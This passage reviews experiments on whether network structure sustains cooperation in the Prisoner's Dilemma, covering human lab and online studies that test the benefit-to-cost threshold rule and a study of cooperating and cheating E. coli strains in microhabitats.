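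Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that payoff differences between neighbours did not predict what a player did next. If people respond to their neighbours' choices but not their neighbours' earnings, they have no reason to copy a hub because of its high payoff. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators on very different networks and found the same level of cooperation as in a well-mixed population.

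### When a fixed network did help

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments used payoffs under which theory predicts no benefit from a network. They tested the rule, derived by Ohtsuki and colleagues for weak selection, that the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed the number of neighbours k for a network to favour cooperation. Traulsen and colleagues had used a ratio of 3 with four neighbours. For the payoffs used by Grujić and colleagues, a generalised version of the rule gives 5.67, which is below their eight neighbours per player.

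In the laboratory, Rand and colleagues set the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) at 6 and gave each player two neighbours (k = 2). Cooperation stayed high when players kept their places on a ring and declined when they changed places every round. Online, they recruited 1,163 people and tried ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game if b/c was greater than k, and kept falling otherwise. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c was greater than k.

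Cooperators surrounded by cooperators also explored less when b/c exceeded k, switching to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% otherwise. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation at similar rates in both cases, 17.4% and 15.7%. These rates alone would give 77% cooperators in the first case and 53% in the second. People may therefore explore less when cooperation is going well, whereas most models use a fixed mutation rate.

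The largest experiment is a problem for this account. The payoffs used by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also give 5.67, which is more than the four neighbours on their lattice and the average of about three on their other network. Yet cooperation fell on both. Rand and colleagues point out that each network had only one run and that the players were high-school students, who may have explored more. Either could matter, but cooperation declined in almost the same way in two groups of over 600 people, so bad luck in a single run is not a convincing explanation. The condition worked well on small rings but still needs testing on large lattices.

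Even on the rings, the experiments did not confirm the theory's long-run prediction. On an infinite lattice under weak selection, cooperators should take over completely when the ratio is above the threshold. The participants instead kept a mixture of cooperation and defection, as we would expect from people who continue to explore.

### What a few dozen rounds can show

Everybody chooses in every round, so 50 rounds correspond to about 50 generations. That is long enough to measure how players respond to their neighbours and how quickly cooperation falls at the start, but much too short to measure a long-run distribution if behaviour is still changing.

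Traulsen and colleagues state that their groups did not reach a stationary state. They estimated that 38% of first-round choices did not fit "copy the best neighbour", and that this fraction fell by about 4% of its value each round. By round 25 it would be about 15%. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 1% around round 95, and a group of sixteen could then spend long periods with everyone defecting. If the fraction levelled off instead, cooperators and defectors would continue to coexist, and the data from the 25 rounds are compatible with either outcome.

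Longer experiments leave similar uncertainty about whether cooperation would last. In the study by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, cooperation was still declining slowly after 51 rounds, which they attribute to conditional cooperators steadily switching to defection. In the 169-player experiment, cooperation looked constant after about 25 rounds, but a slow decline would have been hard to detect. A fall of 0.1 percentage points per round would lower cooperation by only three points over the next 30 rounds, about as much as it can change by chance from one round to the next. At that rate, 20% cooperation would disappear within 200 rounds.

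For the online rings, "stable" describes only the last seven or eight rounds. Finding no significant trend over so few rounds is weak evidence that cooperation would last indefinitely. The contrast with the other treatments, where cooperation fell over the same rounds, is more informative.

### Cooperating and cheating bacteria

Bacteria reproduce quickly and do not reason about their neighbours, so they are closer to the players in the models than people are. In *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Hol, Galajda and colleagues (2013) studied two strains of *Escherichia coli*, a normal strain that they treat as cooperators and a mutant strain that they treat as cheaters. When food runs short, the normal bacteria slow their growth, which preserves resources for the whole population, while the mutants keep growing and use up what the others have saved.

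Hol and colleagues first mixed cooperator and cheater strains in shaken flasks, with cheaters starting at 10% to 90%, and followed 15 cultures for about seven and a half days. By the end, the cheaters' share was rising whatever its starting level. On the first day, whichever strain was more common tended to gain, as in a stag hunt. The growth rates then fitted a prisoner's dilemma, came close to a snowdrift game on days three and four, and fitted a prisoner's dilemma again from day five. Projecting from the trend, the researchers expect cooperators to die out eventually in such flasks.

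They also put equal numbers of both strains into 20 microscopic habitats, each with 85 connected chambers a tenth of a millimetre wide. For up to five and a half days, the cheaters' share of the population in each habitat fluctuated around one half, although individual chambers ranged from almost no cheaters to almost all cheaters. The result was the same in a single long chamber with the same total volume. The bacteria formed their own clusters there, so coexistence did not depend on walls between chambers.

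This experiment shows that cheaters lost their advantage in the microhabitats, but it does not show that anything restored the mixture after a disturbance. Neither strain had a consistent advantage within the chambers, whether cheaters were rare or common, so a large population that starts with equal shares can stay close to them for a long time just because random drift is slow. A better test would start whole habitats with 10% and 90% cheaters, as in the flasks. If the two groups converged on the same share, something would be sustaining the mixture.

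Hol and colleagues kept their runs short to avoid new cheater mutants, which typically emerge in cultures of normal bacteria after eight to ten days. In a run lasting a few weeks, cheaters could therefore reappear even in a habitat that had lost them.
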